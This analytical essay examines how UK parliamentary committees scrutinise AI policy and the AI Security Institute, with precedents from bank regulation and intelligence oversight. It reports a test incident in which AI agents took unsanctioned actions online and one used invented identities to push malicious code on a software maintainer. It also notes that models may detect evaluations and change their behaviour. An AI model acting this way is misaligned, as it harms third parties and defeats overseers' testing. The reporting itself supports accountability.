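The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed *Guardrails for growth* on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing, and published it eight days later. To fill the ten gaps it had identified, the committee suggested combining five approaches: specific laws against known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

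Twelve days after publication, Burnham announced four principles of his own. According to the official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), he called for human control of AI at every level, openness about risks, and independent checks on developers, perhaps by experts working inside the companies. His last principle was that AI should be a force for good. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a press release from the Prime Minister's Office that afternoon, defined this as building AI for purposes such as science and medicine and keeping it away from bad actors.

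| Gap in *Guardrails for growth* | Closest principle | Match |
|---|---|---|
| I. Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | None | None |
| II. Legal powers to get access to models | Independent checks | Loose: experts would need access but gain no right to it |
| III. Independent verification of safety claims | Independent checks | Close |
| IV. Controls on internal use, training and containment | Human control | Loose: a similar aim with no specific controls |
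| V. Safety evidence before release | Openness about risks | Loose: developers share what they know, but not necessarily before release |
| VI. Mandatory incident reporting | Openness about risks | Close, though not mandatory |
| VII. Powers to restrict or halt deployment | Human control | Loose: people can step in when AI goes wrong, but government gains no power to stop a company |
| VIII. Safeguards for irreversible release | AI as a force for good | Loose: the aim is to keep models from bad actors, with no rules on release |
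| IX. Liability and redress | None | None |
| X. Protection for whistleblowers | None | None |

Seven of the ten gaps have some counterpart in the principles, so Byrne could reasonably tell Burnham that the principles echoed his committee's report. But only two of the matches are close, and the principles are so broad that almost any report on AI safety would match several of them.

The biggest difference is over the law. The committee wanted duties and powers that the UK could enforce. Burnham instead asked companies to be transparent, offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, and proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", for the UK's 2027 G20 presidency. Demand for legislation continued after he set out his principles. On 4 December, Politics Home's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026) reported that Onwurah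 wanted urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten the encryption that protects the internet.

### Who can take the credit

The two close matches, independent verification and incident reporting, are weak evidence that the report influenced Burnham, because many people were already proposing both. Suppose there was a 90% chance he would include them if he had drawn on the report, and a 70% chance if he had not. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the report had influenced him would raise that to only 56%.

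Burnham adopted nothing from the report that he could not easily have got elsewhere. Protection for whistleblowers would have been much stronger evidence of the committee's influence. To use invented figures, if the chance of finding it among the principles was 30% with the committee's influence and 3% without, its presence would have raised the probability of influence from 50% to 91%. Unusual proposals are better evidence than popular ones because they are less likely to be adopted without the committee's influence.

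The wording is also weak evidence of the committee's influence. The committee warned in its report that frontier AI was advancing faster than people could manage the risks. Eleven days later, AISI wrote to Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. The similarity need not come from the report, because Narayan's statement of 7 September had already raised the possibility of AI advancing faster than the techniques to control it. Burnham also used the word "guardrails", which is in the report's title, but he attributed it to President Trump.

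In the transcript published by Byrne, Burnham credited the principles to conversations with the AI companies, AISI and other leaders. He did not mention the committee's report, but prime ministers have little reason to share credit with a committee, so his silence is weak evidence that the report had no influence. The dates do support his account, though. The cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said attackers had carried out with AI tools, happened on Friday 27 November. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, two days before the session. AISI's letter followed on the Sunday.

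His interest in the subject also predated the report. In September, before the committee's hearing, he had said that AI would be at the top of the G20 agenda. By then the companies were pressing for action too. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a mid-September analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Martin wrote that recent incidents and researchers' warnings had pushed self-improving AI to the centre of public debate.

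Even Parliament's share of the credit may not belong mainly to Byrne's committee. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had called for immediate government action. It was mostly about discrimination, privacy and access to redress, but it also argued that developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. If ministers eventually change the law on liability, both committees will have a claim to some of the credit.

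On international policy, the committee seems to have followed the government rather than set the agenda. Alongside *Guardrails for growth*, it asked for evidence on how the UK could secure a global convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency. The Prime Minister had already made AI a priority for that presidency, so the committee was helping to shape a plan that ministers had started, which can be useful.

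The Liaison Committee is more likely to have influenced when and where Burnham spoke. Burnham told the chairs that it "felt right" to start the conversation in front of them. The government published its press release and AISI's letter about ten minutes apart that afternoon, so it had clearly prepared the announcement around the session. Burnham also wrote to the chairs the same day (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

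The venue mattered because it allowed follow-up questions. Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would really go along with the principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken to them directly and that some thought intervention was needed. He said little about whether they would comply, but MPs can hold those companies to the view he put on record.

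The committees probably added to the pressure on ministers and influenced when they spoke. The incidents, the companies and AISI seem to have had more influence on what they said. The government's reply to *Guardrails for growth* will be a better test of the report's influence. If ministers accept the case for whistleblower protection or a legal right of access to models, and explain why they now think it necessary, the committee's claim to influence will be much stronger than it was on 30 November.

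### Whether AISI had to answer for itself

Nearly all of this activity concerned AI policy. AISI's own conduct came up mainly because of the incident in its tests. Narayan said that existing best practice on security, together with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented all of the summer's incidents, and that AISI had deliberately given its agents access to the internet. His statement left MPs with the obvious question of why the government's own AI security institute was running such tests without adequate precautions.

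There may be a decent answer. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, published its practical advice on AI agents only in August, the month AISI disclosed the incident. AISI may also have needed internet access to make the tests realistic. But Onwurah's letter, which came a month after the disclosure, did not mention it.

The hearing in October gave MPs a much better opportunity. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the witnesses included de Zoete and Geoffrey Irving, co-founder of an organisation called Resolution. Irving was previously AISI's chief scientist. Former officials are valuable witnesses because they no longer have to speak for a minister, although they still have to protect confidential information. MPs could ask Irving how AISI had weighed realism against safety when designing its tests, then put his answer to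 the current director two hours later.

In *Guardrails for growth*, the committee described AISI's work as "invaluable" and wanted its voluntary access to models and its staff's expertise protected and strengthened. On 30 November Burnham called AISI a "global asset" and used its warning to justify his announcement. Both the committee and the Prime Minister now relied on the institute's reputation. MPs who want AISI to have legal powers have a reason not to draw attention to its mistakes, because a row about its competence would help opponents of those powers.

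AISI did quite well on Bovens's test of information. It stopped the relevant work, investigated and published what it found. Narayan then told MPs that AISI was introducing tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring of tests, and stronger sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running models), but he gave no dates. A committee could add all three to a log of promises and ask who outside AISI will check that they work.

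There was little sign that AISI faced consequences for the accident. It gained a bigger international role, and the Budget allocated another £500 million to testing frontier AI, cyber defences and protecting public services. Giving more money to a body that has had an accident can be sensible, particularly if it lacked the staff or equipment to work safely. But MPs could not judge the decision without knowing whether a lack of money was the problem.

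The committee's proposals could also cover AISI, depending on how the government drafts them. If a duty to report incidents applied only to the companies that develop AI models, it would not cover a government body that tests those models, even though AISI's incident affected real people and organisations. Requiring AISI to report under the same rules and deadline would be a modest change, and MPs would no longer have to rely on the institute's willingness to disclose its mistakes.

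Narayan refused in January to discuss which models AISI was testing, but the government can be quite open about AISI when the news is good. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that in September, after the expert's warning, a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The government disclosed the test because it wanted to reassure people, without a committee having to ask.

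## What committees cannot see

MPs cannot see most of the record of AISI's testing, which includes the GPT-6 Astra test. To judge whether AISI does its job well, a committee would need to know what it tested, what it found, what it told the companies and how the companies responded. Ministers have released some of this, and AISI publishes a good deal itself. But the clearest example of a company withholding a model came from the press. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026.

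| What a committee would need | Status | What is public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models AISI tested, and when | Partly public | A total (over 30 by October 2025) and some names, but no full list or dates | Narayan |
| How it tested them | Partly public | Some of its testing software and methods | AI Security Institute |
| What it found | Partly public | Overall trends and results for some models | Narayan |
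| What it advised companies to do | Withheld | Isolated examples | Government reply to MPs, January 2025 |
| What companies changed | Mostly withheld | Changes that companies chose to describe | Government reply to MPs, January 2025 |
| Which requests companies refused | Mostly withheld | The Mythos 5.1 case | Stan |

Much of what AISI publishes is about AI in general. In May, for example, it reported that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. That helps MPs decide on policy, but it doesn't show whether AISI's tests are any good or whether companies listen to its advice.

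Companies occasionally publish some of the missing information. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses that AISI and its American counterpart had found in their safeguards, and how the companies had responded. These accounts are decent evidence that AISI finds real problems, but the companies chose which problems to describe and had little reason to publicise any advice they ignored.

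MPs also have little information about the terms on which AISI gets access to models. The government has published general, non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that set out shared aims. It has not published the detailed testing agreements, so MPs cannot check how long AISI gets with a model or whether the company can veto publication of the results. If companies do have a veto, MPs can infer very little from a lack of critical findings on AISI's website.

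Freedom of information requests are unlikely to produce those agreements. The Freedom of Information Act covers AISI because it is part of a government department, but the Act has exemptions for commercial interests, policy advice and information that a company supplied in confidence. Australia has similar exemptions. When its Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released a 43-page file on Anthropic, it blanked out whole pages as material obtained in confidence. The department did release part of a briefing for ministers about to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Its first listed aim was to encourage Anthropic to invest in Australia.

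A similar document would be useful to a British committee. MPs could see whether ministers were seeking investment from a company while AISI was supposed to be testing that company's products rigorously, though they would learn nothing about the models themselves.

### What ministers said about access in 2026

In January, Narayan refused to give a running commentary on models, citing "commercial and security sensitivities", and said that AISI aimed to publish results where it could. In February, an MP asked more narrowly what information the department held on AISI's assessment of Grok, xAI's model. Two weeks later, in *Grok*, Narayan (2026) repeated the line about running commentary and did not confirm that there had been an assessment. The same day, he answered a question about whether the government's modelling of frontier AI risks was adequate with a general description of AISI's purpose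 and partners.

Ministers were much more open when they raised the subject themselves. In June a minister told the Lords that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief. In October Narayan announced that AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon at the time.

This inconsistency undermines the policy. Intelligence agencies often refuse to confirm or deny even harmless claims, because if they denied only the false ones, their silence would reveal the true ones. The method works only if they use it every time. Once ministers start naming models when the news is good, MPs may reasonably suspect that silence about a model means AISI never got it. That suspicion could be unfair to a company that cooperated quietly, and it doesn't give a committee reliable information.

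AISI's loss of access to new models in September was a more serious test of how open ministers would be. Stan reports that the US Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico broke the story on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations, and de Zoete acknowledged that AISI did not have it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, adds that AISI also looked set to miss Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

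The White House then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American companies could share models with AISI again. Butcher says in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) that the change followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan.

Narayan told the House the next day that the government had been working to "retain access". An MP who relied on his statement would not have learned that AISI had lost any access. Narayan did not list the models AISI had missed or say whether it had since tested them. The Commons was away for the party conferences when the story broke, so he had a fair excuse for not making a statement then, but by 12 October he was already updating MPs on AISI's access. Ministers had good diplomatic reasons to avoid embarrassing the White House,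 but MPs needed to know that a foreign government could interrupt the institute's work with a request to two companies.

### The case for confidentiality

AISI can do the most good before a company releases a model. Suppose its testers find a way to make an unreleased model explain how to produce a dangerous virus. If they tell the company privately, it can fix the problem before a criminal discovers it. But if the company expects the flaw to appear in a committee report, it may refuse to give AISI access to its next model, and no law would prevent that. Publishing one flaw would then leave the public exposed to others that no outsider had looked for.

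Detailed results can also help attackers after release. A list of the harmful requests that a model agreed to, with the wording that worked, shows how to misuse it. Publishing the tests can also make them useless, because developers could train models on the questions. Recent models can already detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, as Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, and publishing more about AISI's tests may make them easier to recognise.

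Confidentiality also protects the advice that officials give ministers. A tester who thinks a company's safeguards are poor should be able to say so bluntly. If testers expect the company's lawyers to read their notes, they will probably soften their criticism, and the minister will make decisions on worse information. Defenders of confidentiality can add that the minister sees everything and answers to Parliament, so somebody accountable always knows what AISI found.

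### A good institute or a compliant one

A committee would see much the same thing whether AISI was doing its job well or badly. One institute might test hard, find serious flaws and argue with companies until they fix them. Another might run gentle tests, find little and avoid arguments to keep its access. Both could report that they have tested more than 30 models and that companies cooperate with them. The second might even look better, since companies would praise it more warmly and have less reason to keep it away from their models.

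Continued access is therefore poor evidence of AISI's quality, although ministers often point to it. The minister's knowledge cannot replace the committee's either, because ministers promote AISI as a national success and would share the embarrassment if it turned out to be weak. Committees exist partly because ministers cannot be the only judges of their own departments.

The record so far suggests that AISI can publish some kinds of information without losing its access to companies' models. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, both of which they had tested before release. Both companies continued to give AISI access to their models. In August 2026 AISI named a model from each company in its report on the incident in its own tests, and by September it had also tested GPT-6 Astra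 before that model's public release. Some of that testing may have taken place before the August report, which makes it weaker evidence that the report left AISI's access intact.

The loss of access in September 2026 is evidence that the risk of withdrawal is real, but not that publicity causes it. A US official told Politico that the White House had acted "because they're American companies" and said this had been its policy with every new frontier model. AISI lost access even though it had been discreet about its findings.

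The companies probably agreed to most of these publications, or at least knew about them in advance, so we can learn little from these cases about what would happen if a minister published a damaging result against a company's wishes. It would be reckless to find out by trying it with a model that AISI badly needs to test.

But a committee could learn a lot from information that carries much less risk. AISI could publish once a year how many models it had tested before release, how many serious problems it had reported, how many of those the companies had fixed, and how many requests they had refused. Those figures would be useless to an attacker and would not expose an official's private advice. Publishing them annually would also make it harder for rivals to work out when a launch was coming. Russell and Benton found that government accepted 61% of committees' requests for disclosure, so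 a committee would have a reasonable chance of getting at least some of these figures.

There are only a handful of leading developers, so even a total might identify one of them. If AISI reported a single refusal in a year when one company had conspicuously not mentioned AISI, readers would guess which company had refused. AISI could also improve its figures by counting trivial problems as serious, and catching that would require someone independent to look at the files. Some legislatures let a few members read secret papers for such reasons.

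American regulation of medical devices is a useful comparison. Rost rates six arrangements for governing AI and judges accountability to be strong at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves devices that use AI. The FDA publishes summaries of its decisions and a database of reports of harm, and it can withdraw a device's authorisation. This suggests that a body can handle commercial secrets and still give the public enough information to judge its work. But manufacturers need the FDA's approval to sell those devices, whereas AI companies can stop cooperating with AISI. The comparison therefore supports a legal right of access as much as it supports openness.

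Rost also points to a problem that disclosure would not solve. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, AISI may keep complete and honest records and still be wrong about the model. A committee that obtained every document would repeat the mistake. It would need to ask how AISI checks whether a model has noticed the test, and how much confidence AISI has in its results when it can't tell.

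### The meeting that went unconfirmed

The committee had difficulty arranging a meeting with AISI in the summer of 2026, for reasons unrelated to commercial secrets. According to the Business and Trade Committee, Byrne introduced ministers on 8 July as the "final panel" in his committee's inquiry into AI and the workforce. The committee asked that month to meet AISI as well. On 7 September, Byrne wrote to de Zoete that the meeting was "central" to the evidence the committee needed to finish that inquiry, and that the difficulty in arranging it was not how MPs expected public institutions to work with Parliament.

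He asked for a date when Parliament was sitting, and the hearing took place in the first week after the conference break. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee held it for a different inquiry, a new one into AI adoption, safety and governance. Members had asked for a meeting, which could have been private, and eventually got a public hearing.

A public hearing is better for holding AISI to account because the answers go on the record. A private one might have been more useful for learning how AISI works, since de Zoete could have spoken more freely about companies. MPs needed both, with the private meeting first so that they knew what to ask in public.

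The committee was still waiting for a meeting date when AISI had the most serious accident it has disclosed. Dealing with the accident may explain part of the delay, but it doesn't explain why nobody confirmed for almost two months that a meeting would happen.

### How Parliament learned of AISI's own incident

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AISI ran AI agents through two cyber challenges. Its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, records 122 attempts and 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. According to Pinsent Masons, AISI used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison notes that the models' safety filters were off. In the worst incident that Pinsent Masons describes, an agent tried to slip harmful code into open-source software and used invented online identities to press the software's maintainer to approve it.

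The attempts failed, and AISI said it knew of no real-world harm. It identified the behaviour on 28 July and published its account a week later, calling the episode "a serious security incident that warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action". It also said active monitoring would have caught the behaviour sooner, according to Dunton in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Without that monitoring, the activity had gone on for up to four days.

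Parliament was on its summer break when AISI published the report, so MPs could learn of the incident only from AISI's website and the press. Narayan's written statement came on 7 September, almost five weeks later. Ministers cannot make written statements when the House is not sitting, but they can write to a committee chair at any time. A minister could have sent a short letter on 4 August telling MPs what had happened and whom to ask about it.

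The statement was also much less informative than AISI's own report. Narayan discussed the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI together and listed what agents had done across all of them. He mentioned attempts to get people to upload malicious code, but did not connect them with AISI. He also did not give the number of instances or name the models. An MP who read only his statement would know that an incident had occurred during an AISI test with internet access, but not that an agent AISI was testing had tried to trick a real software developer.

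Narayan did say in the statement that every organisation affected by the summer's incidents had met the cyber security standards in its own jurisdiction. Ordinary good practice had therefore not been enough to keep these agents out, which made the testers' own precautions more important.

In this case AISI had already published the facts, and Parliament's problem was getting them from the minister. A committee that relies mainly on ministerial statements may miss the best evidence, even when it has been published.

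### The ARIA chair's job at Anthropic

MPs had a similar difficulty over the conflict of interest at the research funding agency ARIA. Its founding chair, Matt Clifford, had been AI adviser to the previous Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, and had devised the government's AI action plan, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. At the start of September 2026 it emerged that he was taking a full-time job at Anthropic but intended to remain ARIA's chair.

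Anthropic said that the ARIA chair's work with governments would not conflict with his role at the agency, and that he would stay out of any ARIA business involving Anthropic under an arrangement with the business department, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*. That would deal with obvious conflicts, such as a grant to Anthropic, but would do less about what he might learn from the rest of ARIA's work, much of it related to AI. In a letter published by the House of Commons, Onwurah asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic. She also asked what assessment the government had made before it let him keep the post, and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by stepping aside from decisions.

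She wrote on a Friday, and Clifford resigned the following Monday, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) connects the resignation with the concern she had raised. The press had also covered the appointment critically, so she may deserve only part of the credit, but few committee letters have such a quick result.

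Byrne wrote to the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, on the day of the resignation. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he asked six questions, including when Clifford had told ministers about the job, what was in the arrangement with the department, and whether the government would publish its assessments and advice. He also complained that the department had not told his committee directly about the resignation.

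After resigning, Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November, at the business secretary's request and with safeguards, while the government looked for a successor, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Onwurah still wanted to see the conflict assessments. Byrne had asked for a reply by 11 September and Onwurah by 18 September, but there is no sign that the government has published an answer to either. Under Bovens's tests, the MPs should have received the information before any consequence followed, but they obtained the resignation without it.

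The government would struggle to argue that such assessments have to stay secret. According to *Matt Clifford* (Clark, 2025), it published the steps Clifford agreed to take to manage his outside interests when he became Starmer's adviser. When the former Prime Minister Rishi Sunak took a paid role with Anthropic, the official watchdog on such jobs, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, published its reasoning in its *Advice Letter* (2025). The case for publishing the ARIA assessment is stronger because Clifford planned to hold both jobs at once, whereas Sunak had left ministerial office.

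When Parliament created ARIA in 2022, it made the agency harder to examine by exempting it from the Freedom of Information Act. Journalists can still use the Act to request papers from the department, but not from ARIA.

ARIA does not test AI models, but AISI also recruits from the companies and depends on their goodwill. In 2024 the Lords committee recommended that the public be told how senior AI appointees' conflicts of interest were resolved, but ministers did not commit to this. If they had, and had applied it across their AI appointments, Onwurah and Byrne might have had an answer without writing.

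### Whether MPs know what to ask

Even a committee with full access would need to understand what it was reading. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, while a select committee has a small staff who also have to cover everything else done by the department it oversees.

*UK parliamentary select committees*, by the LSE GV314 Group, provides the broadest evidence on how committees handle experts. In early 2019 the group surveyed 919 people who had given evidence to committees of both Houses, including a Lords inquiry into AI, to find out whether members were gathering evidence or grandstanding (performing for an audience). It found some grandstanding, but not enough to suggest that committees were failing to collect evidence properly. One witness complained of "simple ignorance of the evidence available", though such harsh comments were uncommon.

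The survey is reassuring about how committees treat outside experts, but it is weaker evidence of how well they question a body like AISI. It excluded by design ministers and civil servants, who attend because of their jobs. Witnesses can also more easily judge whether members were polite and interested than whether they missed the important question.

At a Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing in February 2026 (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*), Baroness Chakrabarti, a human rights lawyer, asked Narayan which UK regulators could block an AI system that was too risky to deploy. He could name only the rules on automated decisions, and said that most regulators check compliance after release. When she suggested that the UK had no real system of prior approval for AI, he did not dispute it. Her questioning established an important gap in the law within a few minutes.

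Narayan then said that AISI filled part of the gap by assessing models before release and helping developers reduce the risks. The obvious follow-up was to ask how often developers had made the changes AISI wanted, but the chair moved on to an international treaty. This is understandable, because the committee's subject was human rights, but it shows how a minister's general assurance about AISI can go on the record untested.

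Onwurah, an engineer who once worked for the communications regulator, attended as a guest. She challenged Narayan for making AI sound like just another statistical method. He replied that it was a significant advance but not "some radically new magical thing", and she answered that its effects were new even if the technology was not. She clearly knew enough to argue with him, yet in her September letter she asked what confidence the government had that developers' safety tests were "sufficiently robust", which a minister can answer with general reassurance. It would have been harder to avoid a question about how many tests AISI had repeated and how often it had got a different result.

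The choice of witnesses can also limit what a committee learns. At the hearing on 13 October, three of the four company witnesses had "policy" in their job titles. Anthropic's witness was Lord Booth-Smith, a member of the House of Lords. The last panel included AISI's director but none of the scientists who run its tests. Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, was on the first panel, but he shared an hour with three other witnesses, which would have given him about 15 minutes if they split the time equally.

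Parliament gives members some technical help. The House of Commons Library published Rough's introduction to AI safety the day before the hearing, and committees can appoint specialist advisers. A library briefing can explain what a model evaluation is, but its writers, like MPs, cannot see AISI's unpublished results.

More ambitiously, a committee could ask an adviser with the right skills to repeat one of AISI's published tests on a publicly available model, using some of the evaluation software the institute has released. If the results differed from AISI's, MPs could ask de Zoete to explain why, without needing a company's permission.

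## How committees have reached confidential records in finance, intelligence and technology

Long before AISI existed, bank regulators and intelligence agencies were telling legislatures that their files contained other people's secrets. Legislatures have seen some of those files anyway, and their methods suggest what might work for AISI. One important difference is that an AI company embarrassed by AISI could refuse to show it the next model, whereas a bank embarrassed by its regulator must still hand over its records by law.

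### Reviewers inside the bank regulator

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) failed in October 2008, and the government put £45.5 billion into it to prevent a collapse. In December 2010 its regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), announced in a 298-word statement that it would take no further action over the failure. Almost all the material behind that statement was secret, including reports that the accountants PwC had written for the investigation. The law severely limited what the FSA could release from a case it had dropped.

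Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the Commons Treasury Committee, wrote to the FSA's chairman, Lord Turner, to ask for more. Turner kept the PwC reports secret but offered to publish a summary of them and a full account of why RBS had failed, including the FSA's own mistakes. MPs would then have had to trust the FSA to describe its own failure fairly. So in May 2011 the committee announced, in *Independent review of Financial Services Authority Report on RBS* (2011), that Bill Knight, a former head of a City law firm, and Sir David Walker, a senior banker, would check the FSA's account before publication.

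The Financial Services Authority (FSA) agreed to the review, so the Treasury Committee did not have to force access. According to the FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), the committee's reviewers had full access to the FSA's review team and everything the team held. Lawyers and accountants assisted the reviewers, who could recommend further inquiries and met RBS and other interested parties. Their main task was to tell MPs whether the FSA's report was a "fair and balanced" summary of the evidence. According to MPA's *Treasury Committee forces FSA report into RBS failure*, no parliamentary committee had previously sent its own advisers into a public body of this kind to examine its actions.

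Mortgage Solutions' *TSC advisers pressured FSA to scrutinise role in RBS failure* (2011) lists five important areas in which the reviewers asked for changes. Three concerned the FSA itself. The reviewers wanted more on how far the FSA's board had set or approved the regulator's policies before the crash, how the FSA had responded to RBS's takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, and why its investigators had looked at some subjects and not others. The other two areas concerned RBS's chief executive, Sir Fred Goodwin, and its board. The three requests about the FSA are the best evidence that the arrangement worked, because an organisation writing about itself is most likely to be brief on these subjects.

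The published report ran to more than 400 pages. The FSA admitted that it had assigned too few people to supervise large banks and had not challenged RBS enough. It also referred to a 2005 letter in which its then chairman had assured Tony Blair that it used only a fraction of the staff American regulators used on similar banks.

In *FSA should have intervened in RBS takeover of ABN AMRO* (2012), the Treasury Committee recommended requiring regulators to approve major bank takeovers. The FSA had already recommended this in its own report, so the committee deserves only some of the credit for the idea. It deserves more credit for the existence of the FSA's report and for its use of reviewers, a method other committees could copy. According to the committee's announcement, it used reviewers again in 2013, when the FSA was preparing a report on the failure of another bank, HBOS.

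The reviewers were paid and had a small staff. The Independent's *Walker and Knight asked to review FSA report on RBS* predicted a delay of many months, and the report came out seven months after the committee announced the review. Some of that time went on legal requirements unrelated to the reviewers. The FSA had to get consent from RBS and certain individuals to use their confidential information, and it had to let everyone it criticised comment on a draft.

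Goodwin's lawyers used that opportunity to get the FSA to change a passage suggesting that he had lacked the experience to run an international bank. The Herald reported that the public found out because Knight told the committee about the change, which he said he thought was fair. Without a reviewer who had seen both versions, MPs would have had no independent opinion on whether the FSA had conceded too much to the lawyers.

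Walker agreed to become chairman of Barclays the following year. Nothing suggests that this affected his review, but people who understand a specialised industry well enough to judge its overseer have often worked in that industry or soon will, and AISI's reviewers would have the same problem.

### Publishing the regulator's secret report

In 2018 the Treasury Committee went further and published a confidential report itself. The report concerned RBS's Global Restructuring Group (GRG), a unit for small businesses in financial trouble, which customers accused of profiting from them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the FSA's successors, had appointed the consultancy Promontory to investigate in January 2014, using its power to order an outside expert's review of a firm. Promontory delivered its report in September 2016, but the FCA published only a short summary because disclosing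 confidential information from such a review without consent is a crime.

The BBC said in August 2017 that it had seen the report, and the committee called for full publication. According to RPC's *FCA allows confidential report to be scrutinised by Treasury Select Committee*, the FCA's chief executive, Andrew Bailey, offered a detailed summary instead. When the committee refused the offer, he agreed to let a legal adviser of its choosing compare the summary with the original. Bailey called this an exceptional case that set no precedent, although the committee had made a very similar arrangement with the FSA.

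The committee appointed two barristers, Andrew Green and Fraser Campbell. Green judged the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) summary fair and balanced, but HuffPost's *FCA Summary Of Report Into RBS Restructuring Unit ‘Fair And Balanced’* reports that he also found it had left out information about how much GRG's managers knew. The FCA accepted the barristers' recommended changes, according to its *FCA publishes Final Summary of RBS’s treatment of SME customers*.

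RBS then told the committee that it would not object to publication. In its *Statement on RBS's Global Restructuring Group*, the FCA said that it was now content to publish, but still needed other people's consent and would ask for it after finishing its own investigation. On 7 February 2018 the committee's new chair, Nicky Morgan, gave the FCA until 16 February to publish the report or hand it over.

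Bailey's reply, in the Financial Conduct Authority's *RBS Global Restructuring Group (GRG)* (2018), set out the legal obstacles and asked Morgan to confirm in writing that the committee was using its formal power to demand papers. This request probably helped the committee, because a formal order gave Bailey an answer to anyone who accused the FCA of breaking the law by handing over the report. Morgan then warned that the FCA might be in contempt of Parliament if it missed the deadline, as Jones (2018) reported in *MPs use parliamentary powers to order FCA publication of RBS report*.

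Chen (2018) reports in *FCA sends RBS report to committee but declines to publish* that the FCA sent the report to the committee because it could not get all the consents in time. Four days later the committee published it without redactions. It could do so safely because parliamentary privilege stops courts from punishing Parliament for what it says or orders to be published.

In a statement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *United Kingdom Parliament Treasury Committee Update* (2018), Morgan said the report showed that GRG's priority at every level was to make money for RBS, which it did through made-up fees, high interest rates, and taking shares and property from customers. The FCA had already published a long summary, so the main gain was that customers could read the evidence and know it was genuine. The practical results were smaller. The committee opened an inquiry into finance for small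 firms, and in July 2018 the FCA decided it could not discipline GRG's senior managers, partly because much of the unit's business was unregulated.

Publication put the people Promontory had criticised at a disadvantage. The FCA would have had to let them respond before publication, whereas Morgan invited them to send the committee their observations afterwards. RPC also warned that firms might cooperate less with future reviews if they expected publication. That concern is reasonable, but the FCA can order a review without the firm's consent, and AISI cannot.

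A committee also has less power over AISI than it had over the FCA. The FCA is an independent body, so the committee could order it to hand over papers, but only the whole House can demand papers from AISI. This might change if ministers made AISI an arm's-length body.

### A committee with security clearance

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) lets some parliamentarians examine work that the rest cannot see. Its nine members come from both Houses. The Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, the Houses appoint them, and they elect their own chair. They routinely see highly classified material, and the Official Secrets Act makes it a crime for them to disclose it.

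Parliament strengthened the Intelligence and Security Committee's powers in the Justice and Security Act 2013. The intelligence agencies must give the committee the information it asks for unless a minister vetoes the request, and the Act limits what it can ask about operations still under way. Its remit also covers intelligence work in three government departments. A memorandum of understanding with the Prime Minister lists the organisations covered, and AISI is not among them.

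According to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025), agencies may ask the committee to remove material from its reports, but must show how publishing it would damage their work. If the committee refuses and the agency considers the matter serious, the agency's head must argue the case to the committee in person. The committee cannot publish until the Prime Minister is satisfied that nothing in the report would harm the agencies' work. Asterisks in the published text mark where the committee removed material.

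The ISC has found things that an ordinary committee could not have. In its Russia report, it established that the government had not asked the agencies to assess whether Russia had interfered in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. In its 2023 report on China, it called the resources for dealing with the Chinese threat "completely inadequate". Its 2015 report on privacy was also one of the reasons for the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which set out when the agencies can use intrusive powers such as intercepting communications.

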